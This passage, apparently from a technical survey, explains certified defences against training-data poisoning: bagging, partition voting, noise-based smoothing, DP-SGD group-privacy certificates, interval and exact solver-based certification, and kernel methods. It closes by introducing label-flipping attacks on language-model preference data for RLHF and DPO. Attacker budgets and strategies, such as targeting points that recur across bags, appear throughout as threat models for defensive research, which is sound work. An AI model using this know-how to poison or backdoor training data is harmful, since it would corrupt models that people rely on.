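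Bagging is a much older technique, which statisticians introduced to make unstable models more accurate. The defender draws $k$ training points at random with replacement, trains a model on them, and repeats this many times. The final prediction is the most common one among the models. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong proved that bagging is a form of randomised smoothing with its own certificate, for any learning algorithm.

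If the attacker has replaced $r$ of the $n$ training points, a bag contains none of them with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^{k}$$

With 50,000 points, 50 of them poisoned, and bags of 500, this is 0.61. The other 39% of bags contain at least one poisoned point, and the proof assumes that the attacker fully controls the models trained on them. Each of those models can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. The prediction is therefore safe if the gap between the two vote shares exceeds

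$$2\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{r}{n}\Big)^{k}\right)$$

which is 0.79 in the example. At 70 poisoned points, more than half the bags contain one, the required gap exceeds 1, and no vote can be clear enough.

Apart from a negligible rounding term, this argument gives the same condition that Jia and colleagues published for replaced points. They proved that nobody can improve on it without assuming something about the learner, because for any larger number of poisoned points, some learning algorithm would produce the same vote on the clean data and a different winner, or a tie, on the poisoned data. Real learners are probably more robust, since one bad image among 500 rarely determines what a model predicts.

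The required gap is smaller if the attacker can only delete or only add points. Deletion leaves no poisoned bags to vote for the runner-up, so the attacker can only take votes away from the winner. The gap must exceed 0.39 for 50 deletions and 0.65 for 50 additions. The deletion figure is more useful, because undoing an attack that only added points means deleting them. With a vote gap of 0.99, the certificate covers 458 deletions but only 68 replacements, so it matters whether the attacker could have overwritten honest records.

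The vote can withstand at most about $0.69\,n/k$ replaced points. Halving the bag size doubles this limit, but models trained on smaller bags are less accurate and agree less often. On MNIST, with bags of 100 images out of 60,000, Jia and colleagues certified correct predictions on 91.1% of the test images against 100 poisoned points. Harder tasks need larger bags. The default on CIFAR-10 was 500 images, although features from a network pretrained on ImageNet allowed bags of 100 and raised certified accuracy considerably. Using these features requires the pretrained network to be free of poison.

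There are too many possible bags to try them all, so the defender estimates the vote shares from a sample of 1,000 models. Jia and colleagues accept a 0.1% risk that any certificate in the test set is wrong. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, each estimate may then have at most a 1 in 100 million chance of failing. If all 1,000 models agree, the defender can conclude that the winner's true share is at least 0.982. In the running example, this certifies 65 replaced points, compared with 69 if the share were known to be 1. If the estimated shares overlap, the method gives no answer.

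### Splitting the data by a fixed rule

Levine and Feizi proposed Deep Partition Aggregation, a rival method that needs no random sampling. An earlier section described their version for flipped labels, in which every model can use all the training inputs. The general version also allows for poisoned inputs, so each model is trained only on its own part of the data.

A hash function, which turns any training point into a number, assigns each point to one of a fixed number of groups. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of groups. The assignment depends only on the point itself, so adding or removing one point cannot move any other point to a different group. Levine and Feizi then sort the points within each group, fix the random seed, train one model per group and take a vote.

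Adding or deleting a point changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction survives

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or deletions, with one vote subtracted from the gap first if ties go to the runner-up. A vote of 600 to 300 thus withstands about 150. Replacing a point counts as a deletion and an addition, because the new version may land in a different group, so the same vote withstands about 75 replacements. The certificate involves no estimated vote shares and has no chance of error.

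On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half the test images against more than 500 additions or deletions. The number fell to 20 on a 43-class set of German traffic signs and to nine on CIFAR-10. Replacing an image takes one deletion and one addition, so nine changes cover only four replacements, or 0.008% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, so on harder tasks even a cheap attack could exceed what the certificate covers.

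Levine and Feizi also report that their median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were larger than those from bagging. But replacing one training point counts as two changes in their paper and as one in Jia and colleagues'. With 50,000 training points and 500 per model, a partition has 100 groups, and a unanimous vote withstands 25 replacements. Bagging certified 65 replacements in the same situation, but with ten times as many models and a small risk of error.

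Wang and colleagues showed that partition voting is close to the best possible defence if their Lethal Dose Conjecture is true. A defender with $N$ points can split them into $N/n$ groups of $n$ points, where $n$ is just enough for the most data-efficient learner. If the vote is clear, the defence tolerates on the order of $N/n$ poisoned points, which matches the conjectured limit up to a constant factor that still matters in practice. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by cutting the data into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several models, again by a fixed rule.

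### Certifying the whole test set at once

All these certificates cover one prediction at a time. For their collective certificate, Chen and colleagues search for the single attack that changes the winning class for the most test inputs. Their calculation uses a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes each training point, and the number of changed points may not exceed the attacker's budget. Changing a point gives the attacker control of every model trained on it.

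This is an integer programme, which can take exponential time to solve. To make it manageable, Chen and colleagues divide the test inputs into batches, find the worst attack on each batch separately, and add up the damage. The guarantee is still valid because the total allows a different attack on each batch, while a real attacker must use the same attack on all of them. Larger batches give a tighter guarantee but take longer, and batches of one input give the pointwise count.

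The same analysis showed that ordinary bagging is vulnerable when there are few bags and the attacker knows their contents. With 50 bags of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each image appears in one bag on average, but some appear in several by chance. An attacker who picks those can affect more than half the models with only five images, and certified accuracy falls to zero. The formula of Jia and colleagues would allow up to 34 poisoned images with bags of that size because it averages over all possible bags. It is therefore safer to draw the bags after the training data are final, using random numbers the attacker cannot predict.

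Chen and colleagues' remedy is hash bagging, which uses hash functions to limit how many bags any training point can enter. When the combined size of the bags equals the size of the training set, hash bagging is identical to partition voting. The table shows certified accuracy for this case with 50 models. The collective figures come from solving the certification problem in batches.

| Dataset | Additions or deletions | Pointwise | Collective |
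|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 86.35% | 87.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 82.46% | 83.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 58.64% | 61.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 47.05% | 51.13% |

The improvement is modest, at one to four percentage points, because partition voting already spreads the attacker's influence so evenly that the attacks on different test inputs tend to overlap. The collective calculation helped more with ordinary bagging on CIFAR-10, where it raised certified accuracy at the smallest budget from 26.21% to 33.35%.

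### Adding noise inside the bags

Bagging writes off every model that has seen a poisoned point. If the attacker can change each point only slightly, this is too pessimistic, and noise may hide the few changes that do get into a bag. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, combined the two ideas. They draw a bag, then randomly change some of the features and labels in it, and they can do the same to the test input to protect against backdoors. (According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), plain voting covers backdoors as well, provided that the trigger does not work on models trained without poison.)

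BagFlip uses discrete noise. Each feature takes one of a fixed set of values, such as black or white, and the noise leaves it unchanged with a set probability. The attacker may change up to $s$ features in each of $r$ training points. The certificate uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about telling two distributions apart, to find the worst learner consistent with the observed vote.

Suppose, for example, that there are only four possible noisy bags. On clean data they occur with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and on poisoned data with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If a label wins 95% of the vote on clean data, then in the worst case the missing 5% all comes from the fourth bag, whose probability quadruples under the attack. The label then loses 20% of the vote on poisoned data and still wins with 80%.

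Real data gives too many possible noisy bags to enumerate. Zhang and colleagues therefore group the bags by how many poisoned points they contain and by how many more of their features match the clean data than the poisoned data. Poisoning changes the probability of every bag in a group by the same factor, and there are only on the order of $k^2d$ groups for bags of $k$ points with $d$ features. The calculation still takes time on the order of $d^3+k^2d^2$, and some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip does at least as well as earlier certified defences when test inputs are clean, and better against backdoors.

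Smoothing with discrete noise can use a limit on how many pixels change, but not on how much each one changes. Rose and Oprea removed this restriction with a framework that accepts many kinds of noise. The defender sets the four budgets described earlier (for the count, inputs, labels and test input), then chooses noise for each part of the data. The attacker may replace points but not add or delete them.

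Their certificates use f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, which includes the KL divergence from the previous section. The easiest to work with is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If poisoning can change the distribution of noisy bags by a total variation of at most $\tau$, the winner loses at most $\tau$ of the vote and the runner-up gains at most $\tau$, so the prediction cannot change if the gap between them is above $2\tau$.

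To bound τ, Rose and Oprea consider bags with the same number of poisoned points together, and average over that number. If $m$ of the $n$ training points are poisoned, each by a distance of at most Δ, and the defender adds Gaussian noise to the features, the result is

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} P(s)\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right)$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that a bag of $k$ points contains $s$ poisoned ones. A clean bag contributes nothing. With no noise, every other bag counts in full, and the formula becomes the bagging certificate. With noise, a bag that contains one slightly altered image counts only in part.

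The running example has 50 poisoned points out of 50,000 and bags of 500. If each poisoned image is changed by a length of 1, noise of 0.5 reduces the required vote gap from 0.79 to 0.57. For a vote of 99% to 1%, RAB certifies robustness to one such image, plain bagging to 67, and bagging with noise to at least 100. This assumes that the noise does not make the models disagree more, but in practice it will.

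Rose and Oprea use hockey-stick divergences, a more general family, to get tighter certificates than total variation alone can give. For replaced points, their framework reproduces the certificates of Jia and colleagues and of BagFlip exactly. It is also much faster than BagFlip when the attacker can change only a few features, because its running time depends on that number rather than on the total number of features.

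### When noise helps

The benefit of noise disappears quickly as the attacker's changes get larger. In the running example, changes of length 2 bring the required gap back up to 0.76, almost the same as without noise. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern on MNIST. With noise of 0.5 and bags of 100, the certificates were substantially larger than those of plain bagging when each image could change by a length of 1, but the advantage was nearly gone at a length of 2, which corresponds to turning four black pixels white. A defender who lets strangers upload whole images cannot assume such a limit, so plain bagging is as good for them and simpler.

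More noise does not solve the problem, because it also makes the images harder to classify. Plain bagging always had the highest accuracy when there was no poisoning to certify against. The type of noise mattered less than the amount. Uniform noise was competitive only when the attacker's limit applied to the sum of all the pixel changes and less than about 1.2% of the data was poisoned. Under the same kind of limit, Laplace noise beat Gaussian noise only marginally, when 1.5% or more of the data was poisoned.

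Rose and Oprea compared bagging plus noise with RAB in a backdoor test on handwritten 1s and 7s, where the attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by a length of 1. RAB's certificates were trivial beyond 0.5% poisoning, while bagging plus noise kept a certified accuracy of over 45% at 2%, when about 260 of the 13,007 training images are poisoned. RAB trains every model on all 260 poisoned images, but a bag of 100 images contains only about two, so far less noise is needed to hide them. Bagging clearly did better, but a classifier that always gave the same answer would also score above 45% on this task.

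Label noise was even harder to use. It worked only on tasks with two classes, which the size of the bags helps to explain. The bags in those MNIST experiments contained 30 images, about three of them with wrong labels. A bag of that size gives a model some 15 examples of each digit when there are two classes, but only about three when there are ten, so a single wrong label does a lot of damage. On the 1s and 7s, heavy noise on both features and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set.

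Adding noise to the bags does not help much against slight changes to every training image either, because the noise would have to hide hundreds of changes at once.

### The cost of training many models

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. Their 0.1% risk of a false certificate covers the whole test set, as it does for Jia and colleagues. A unanimous vote can prove a vote share of at least 0.982 with 1,000 models and 0.998 with 10,000.

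Small bags limit the computation needed to train so many models. For CIFAR-10, 1,000 bags of 1,000 images contain a million images, so one pass through all the bags takes about as much computation as 20 passes through the training set. RAB trains each model on the full training set, so one pass for 1,000 models takes 1,000 times as much computation as for a single model. In their MNIST comparison, Rose and Oprea trained the RAB models for only 20 passes instead of 200, but still processed about 60 times as many images as with bags of 100. Partition voting takes the least computation, since its groups add up to exactly one training set.

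After training, a defender who wants the certified prediction still has to run every model on every new input, which may rule out large ensembles for a busy spam filter. All the models must also be reproducible, down to the order of the data and the random seeds, because the deterministic certificates hold only if the same training set always produces the same vote.

For some simple learners, a defender can calculate the vote without training an ensemble. Weber and colleagues showed how to calculate it exactly for classifiers that label an input by its nearest neighbours in the training data. On a table of email statistics, their method reached 98.4% accuracy on clean emails and certified correct predictions on 33% to 42% of the emails whose triggers had fooled the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, where raw pixels are a poor measure of image similarity, its accuracy on clean images was only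 18.8%.

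## Clipping gradients and adding noise to them

Voting keeps corrupted points away from most of the models. A defender can instead train on all the data and limit how far each point can move the model at every step. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, does this by clipping each point's gradient and adding random noise. Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to protect the privacy of people whose records are in the training data. It also helps against poisoning, because if nobody can tell from a model whether a particular record was in the training set, that record cannot have changed the model much.

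### DP-SGD step by step

Each training step has four parts:

1. Build a batch by including each training point independently with probability γ.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each point in the batch. If it is longer than a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$ and keep its direction: $\bar g_i = g_i\,\min(1,\ C/\|g_i\|)$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the total.
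4. Divide by the average batch size and move the parameters against the result.

The defender also has to calculate the total privacy loss, which measures how much the finished model could reveal about any one point. A single step reveals little, because a given point is rarely in the batch and the noise partly hides its gradient. The losses add up over thousands of steps, so longer training weakens the guarantee. Accounting software computes the total from γ, σ and the number of steps, without using the data.

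*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 with typical settings of $C=1$, $\sigma=3$ and an average of 128 images per batch, so γ is 0.00256. The network's batch normalisation layers, which normally rescale each image using averages over the batch, stay fixed at their pretrained values. Otherwise one image could alter the gradients of all the others in its batch, and clipping its own gradient would not limit its effect.

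### What clipping does and what noise does

Clipping limits how far an attacker can push the model in one step. If each point's gradient is clipped to norm $C$ and a batch of $b$ points contains $m$ planted ones, the planted points can move the average gradient by at most $mC/b$, however extreme they are.

For a model that is a single number, clipping each gradient amounts to using Huber's loss. In regression, clipping also limits the effect of leverage, because it caps the product of residual and input. In the ten-point regression, one planted point with an extreme input pulled the slope from 1 to almost zero under both the squared loss and Huber's loss. With every gradient clipped at 1, the planted point pulls the slope $\theta$ down with a strength of 1 and each of the nine honest points pulls it up with a strength of $1-\theta$, so the slope settles at 8/9, or about 0.89.

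Clipping does little against planted points whose gradients have an ordinary length but all point the same way. Sever checks for this pattern. Once the limit is below the length of every gradient, lowering it further does not help, because this shrinks honest and planted gradients in the same proportion.

Adding noise to the gradients makes training random, so clean and poisoned data can produce the same models with similar probabilities. When a clear majority of the trained models give the same answer, a defender can then prove that the majority answer would have been the same if the training data had been clean. Like clipping, noise does not remove the attacker's influence on the gradients, which remains when the noise averages out over many training runs.

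In large models, the noise is much larger than the sum of the clipped gradients. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so with $\sigma=3$ the noise in one step has a length of about 10,000, while the 128 clipped gradients add up to a length of at most 128. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions. Training is much easier from a pretrained network than from scratch.

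Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, provide early evidence that such limits help. They trained a linear model to tell dresses from coats on 10,800 Fashion-MNIST images, plus 100 planted images of dresses with a coat faintly overlaid. During training, the planted images' gradients were larger than the clean images' and pointed in different directions. The difference in size grew when they retrained a network that had already learned the clean images, because the clean gradients were then small. A defender who updates an existing model may therefore gain more from clipping than one who trains from scratch.

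Hong and colleagues then tested DP-SGD on three kinds of model and three datasets. Against random label flips, it halved the loss of accuracy even when the noise was too small to give meaningful privacy, which suggests that clipping accounted for much of the benefit. But random flips are a weak attack. DP-SGD was relatively ineffective against a much stronger availability attack by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, which Hong and colleagues call unrealistic. It did better against a strong targeted attack. It prevented the intended misclassification when the attacker planted a single point, and an attacker who planted several points needed more of them to succeed.

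### From privacy to a certificate

By convention, the privacy parameter shares the letter ε with the contamination rate, but the two are unrelated. A randomised training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one point, and any set of outcomes $B$,

$$P(B \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(B \mid D')$$

If changing one training point can alter the probability of any outcome, such as the trained model calling a particular email spam, by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, then changing $k$ points can alter it by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. This is because each change multiplies the limit by $e^{\varepsilon}$. The property is known as group privacy.

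Suppose the defender trains many models this way, and a share $p_1$ of them predicts the winning label and a share $p_2$ the runner-up. After $k$ changes, the winner still has at least $p_1e^{-k\varepsilon}$ and the runner-up has at most $p_2e^{k\varepsilon}$. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

$$k < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}$$

With $p_1=0.9$, $p_2=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the right side is 2.2, so the certificate covers two points. This is slightly too cautious, because the bound allows for the top class losing votes that no other class gains. With only two classes, changing three points raises the runner-up's share to at most $0.1\,e^{1.5}$, or 45%, which is still a minority.

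The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of changes grows. At $\varepsilon=1$, ten changes could make an outcome 22,000 times as likely. A clearer vote helps only logarithmically. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, going from 90% to 99% raises the formula's certificate from two data points to four. At $\varepsilon=4$, which many developers would accept for privacy, the formula gives no certificate against poisoning even with a vote of 99 to 1.

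Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used the same property to bound average error, which is what an availability attack tries to raise. Let $E$ be the expected test error after training on clean data, averaged over the randomness of training. If the attacker changes, adds or deletes at most $k$ points, the expected error after the attack satisfies

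$$E' \le e^{k\varepsilon}E$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten changed points can raise a clean error of 5% to at most 13.6%. The attacker must change at least seven points to double the error. With 30 changed points, the bound exceeds 100%. This guarantee requires training only one model, whereas a vote requires several. However, it bounds the average error over possible training runs, not the error of the model the defender deploys.

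DP-SGD does not satisfy the definition above, because Gaussian noise makes some extreme outcomes far more likely on one dataset than on the other. It satisfies a weaker version with an allowance δ:

$$P(B \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(B \mid D') + \delta$$

For an error rate, which cannot exceed 1, the bound from Ma and colleagues becomes

$$E' \le e^{k\varepsilon}E + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

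If δ is 0.00001, the extra term adds less than 0.02 percentage points in the example with ten changes. The term also grows exponentially for large $k$.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two private learners that add noise once, either to the training objective or to the finished parameters. Their attacker knows everything except the random draw of the noise. The attacker selects $k$ points using a heuristic, then adjusts them by gradient descent, keeping them within the range the learner accepts. The attacks worked when $k$ was large enough, but did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that privacy may protect better than the bound implies. The gap could also mean that stronger attacks exist.

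### Counting all the changed points at once

Group privacy treats $k$ changes as a sequence of single changes and assumes the worst case for each. For DP-SGD, a defender can get a tighter bound by analysing all the changes together. Liu and colleagues took this approach in 2023. Rose and Oprea explain that this work extended the result of Ma and colleagues from average error to single predictions by improving the group analysis of the noisy, randomly sampled steps.

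The 2026 paper on privacy profiles found a mistake in their proof. When gradients are clipped to length 1, changing $r$ points can shift the total by up to $r$, but the proof used a limit of 1 for every $r$. Certificates based on the original formula are therefore not valid proofs.

The paper also derives a corrected version, but this easy repair is very conservative. It assumes that the shift could be as large as $r$ whenever a batch contains at least one changed point, as if all the changed points arrived together. With 48 changed points and the CIFAR-10 settings, about 12% of batches contain at least one, but only 0.7% contain two or more.

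*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* avoids this by accounting for each possible number of changed points in a batch. Its main tool is the privacy profile, a function $\delta(\varepsilon)$ that gives the smallest valid δ for every value of ε, including negative ones. The profile contains more information than any single pair of ε and δ, and existing software can combine the profiles of thousands of steps. If $p_1$ is a lower bound on the winner's share and $p_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the prediction is safe when

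$$\max_{\varepsilon}\ e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\big) \;+\; \max_{\varepsilon}\ e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\big) \;>\; 1$$

The first term is the lowest share the attacker could leave the winner with. The second is the lowest combined share of all the labels other than the runner-up, so 1 minus that term is the highest share the runner-up could reach. The condition therefore requires the winner's lowest share to exceed the runner-up's highest share. In the earlier example, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a vote of 90 to 10, it certifies three points, while the simple formula certified two.

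If the attacker may add or remove $R$ points in total, the defender has to check $R+1$ cases, from all additions to all removals. Checking each case separately gives a stronger certificate than using one profile that covers them all. For additions and removals, the paper shows that improving on the result requires more information about the learner.

A simple approximation shows how large these certificates are. The paper observes that with this much noise, a step behaves almost like one that uses every point and adds noise of $\sigma/\gamma$. For two classes, a vote share of $p$ and $T$ steps, the certificate then covers roughly

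$$R < \frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\gamma\sqrt{T}}$$

additions or removals. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 take 3,125 steps, and a vote of 99% certifies about 48 changes, or 24 replaced points. Group privacy with the conventional δ of 0.00001 would certify only 25 additions or removals in the same situation, and about 40 with the best choice of δ.

Under the formula, longer training also shrinks the certificate, which falls from 48 changes to 35 at 15 passes, the longest run in the paper. Doubling the noise would double the certificate if the models agreed just as often, but noisier models usually agree less.

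The paper reports higher certified accuracy than the earlier accounting gave. It also compares DP-SGD with partition voting, using 100 groups on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 on MNIST. With 100 groups, a unanimous partition vote withstands about 50 additions or removals, similar to DP-SGD with 99% of the vote, which withstands 48 on CIFAR-10 and 53 on MNIST. With 200 groups, partition voting can withstand up to about 100. To match that on MNIST at the same noise level, DP-SGD would need the winner's share of the vote to exceed 99.999%, and establishing this would require training about a million models.

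DP-SGD also requires more computation than partitioning. Training 1,000 models for eight passes each takes 8,000 passes through the data, and the paper uses 50 altered copies of every image to offset the noise. Its partition models each train for at most 400 passes over their own group, and the groups together make up one copy of the dataset, so the total is at most 400 passes through the data. A defender who only needs a certificate against added or deleted points therefore has little reason to prefer DP-SGD. It makes more sense for someone who already needs privacy or has too little data to divide into 100 groups.

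### An early bound on the worst-case loss

Some certificates need neither noise nor a vote. They follow a fixed training procedure and ask how far any permitted attack could change its result. Steinhardt and colleagues published a forerunner in 2017, an upper bound on the error of simple models. The attacker adds $m$ points from a permitted region $\mathcal F$, for example the inputs that survive an outlier filter. If training minimises the total loss over the clean data $D$ and the planted points $D_p$, then

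$$\max_{D_p\subset\mathcal F}\ \min_\theta\ \big[L(\theta;D)+L(\theta;D_p)\big]\ \le\ \min_\theta\ \Big[L(\theta;D)+m\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the total loss over a set of points and $\ell$ is the loss on one point. The attacker chooses his points before the learner chooses θ on the left side, but after seeing θ on the right, which can only help him. The right side is much easier to compute because the attacker's best reply is to repeat the single worst point $m$ times. When losses cannot be negative, the bound also holds for the loss on the clean data alone.

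The sensor readings show how conservative the bound is. Nine honest readings are all 10, and the attacker may plant one reading between 0 and 20. The right side of the bound is lowest at $\theta=10$, where it equals 100. The attacker's best choice is 0 or 20. Planting 20 moves the mean to 11 and produces a total loss of 90, of which only 9 comes from the honest readings.

Without the region $\mathcal F$, the bound would be infinite for any loss that grows without limit. The method also assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that the loss is convex, which in practice means linear models. It does not track the training steps, so its bound does not loosen as training gets longer.

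### Tracking every reachable parameter

Neural networks have no single minimum to analyse, so a certificate has to follow the training run itself. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, chosen so that no permitted attack can take the parameter outside them. The two limits start out equal, at the parameter's initial value. Each training step then updates them in four stages:

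1. Run every training point through the network with intervals in place of numbers, which gives a range for each output.
2. Work backwards through the network to get a range for each coordinate of each point's gradient.
3. Combine these into a range for the average gradient, allowing for $n$ corrupted points.
4. Subtract the range, multiplied by the step size, from the current parameter limits.

If the attacker can replace points, the third stage requires clipping, since a single new point could otherwise have a gradient of any size. Sosnin and colleagues restrict each coordinate to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, instead of limiting the length of the whole gradient, because their method handles each coordinate separately. For a batch of $b$ points, the upper limit on one coordinate of the average gradient is

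$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest upper limits} + n\kappa\right)$$

The attacker removes the $n$ points whose gradients move the model least in the direction he wants, and replaces them with points whose gradients move it as far in that direction as clipping allows. Clipping is unnecessary if the attacker can only delete points or change them by a limited amount.

After training, the defender runs a test input through the network with the final intervals. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The certificate covers one training run with fixed initial parameters, order of training points and settings. The attacker may know all of these but cannot change them. Training typically takes less than twice as long when the intervals are tracked, and the defender trains one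 model instead of hundreds.

However, the intervals widen with every step. Suppose a batch contains ten honest readings of 10, θ starts at 10, the gradient is $\theta-y$ clipped at 1, the step size is 1, and the attacker may replace one reading. The table compares how far θ could actually move from 10 with the bound given by the intervals.

| Steps | Largest real shift | Shift allowed by the intervals |
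|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.651 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 1.337 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 2.337 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 7.337 |

The real shift levels off because the clean readings pull θ back as soon as it moves. Interval arithmetic doesn't capture this because it combines the highest possible θ with the gradient for the lowest one, although θ cannot have both values at once. The pull therefore widens the computed interval when it should narrow it. From the fifth step on, clipping limits the growth to 1 per step, but by then the interval is too wide to be useful.

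Two other simplifications make the calculation fast but loosen the bounds further. The method finds the worst $n$ points separately for every parameter, although a real attacker has to use the same $n$ points for all of them. It also allows $n$ corrupted points in every batch, although the certificate covers only $n$ in the whole dataset. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require large batches, which dilute the attacker's points, or few passes through the data. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees.

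Their experiments reflect these limits. On household electricity data, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units in batches of 10,000 and got non-trivial bounds on its error even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 points in a batch. Multi-class classification is harder because the usual cross-entropy loss produces very loose intervals. For MNIST they first reduced each image to 32 features, which is safe if the attacker can change only labels. The certificates beat the label smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues when few labels were flipped. An ensemble of 3,000 partition models did better throughout, although it took about 20 hours, compared with seconds for the intervals.

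For larger networks they trained only the last layers. One test started from a small convolutional network that had learned to tell normal from diseased retinas without seeing any examples of drusen, a type of deposit. They then trained its final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and might have had wrong labels. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, the certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy, so the new data were certain to have helped. Like other certificates that rely on pretrained features, this one assumes that nobody poisoned the earlier training.

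### Exact answers for small models

A defender can get tighter bounds by using an optimisation solver on the training steps, which accounts for how the parameters depend on each other. Sosnin and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 128 points arranged in two half-moons. They trained an SVM with ten parameters for 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the bounds over all ten parameters.

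| Method | Steps solved together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation | 14 | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Exact constraints | 1 | 198.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| Exact constraints | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact constraints | 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Most of the looseness in the bounds came from treating the training steps separately. Exact constraints on single steps narrowed the bounds by less than half, while solving all 14 steps together made them 22 times narrower than the intervals. The researchers also retrained the model with every possible single flip and confirmed that each final limit was reached by at least one flip.

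*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) extended this to the whole process by describing the attack, all the training steps and the test as one optimisation problem. Each training point has a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes it. Every solution the solver finds is a real attack, so the best one so far gives a lower limit on the damage the attacker can do. The solver also proves an upper limit on the damage from any attack. When the two limits meet, the defender knows the worst attack exactly. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

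The method works only on very small problems. All the models had a single linear layer, and the training sets contained 80 to 320 points. On a half-moon dataset of 100 points, the solver proved the exact answer within an hour only for fewer than six flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and more than a billion to choose six. The interval method gave a certified accuracy of 0% on all of these datasets because it needs much larger ones.

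The exact method can also reveal attacks a defender might not expect. In one experiment, the attacker could change 50 of the 320 target values in a regression on diabetes data and wanted to keep the training loss high throughout. The optimal attack made the loss swing up and down, so training never settled.

### Wide networks as kernel machines

Certificates based on kernels avoid following the training steps by using a mathematical limit. As a neural network gets wider, each parameter has to move less during training. In the limit of infinite width, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output at the starting parameters. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are under these features:

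$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The kernel depends on the inputs and the network's design but not on the labels, so flipping labels does not change it. The trained network corresponds to an SVM that uses this kernel. Because training an SVM is a convex problem, the certifier can replace training with the conditions that the solution must satisfy. Adding a yes-or-no variable for each label again gives a problem that a solver can solve exactly.

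According to Rose and Oprea, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) and Gosch and colleagues (2026) have used such kernels to certify SVMs and graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as web pages. Their certificates cover several kinds of poisoning, including label flips. Since the method analyses the end of training directly, its bounds do not widen with the number of steps. The network can be as wide as the defender likes, but the solver's problem grows with the number of labels the attacker might flip.

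Sosnin and colleagues point out that the kernel describes a network exactly only in the limit of infinite width, so the certificate may not hold exactly for a network of finite width. A defender who needs a strict guarantee would have to deploy the kernel SVM itself.

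## Protecting language models trained on preference data

Those exact certificates cover models that are tiny compared with a language model, but one stage of language-model training poses a similar problem. After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer they prefer, and train the model to favour the preferred kind. Each pair has a label recording which answer was preferred, and an attacker can flip it.

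### How a flipped comparison enters the loss

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to predict people's choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with a single loss. Their method, DPO, assumes that every answer has a hidden reward, and that people prefer one answer to another with probability $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the two rewards. It reads the rewards off the model's own probabilities. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $y_w$ the winning answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the losing one, the loss for one pair is

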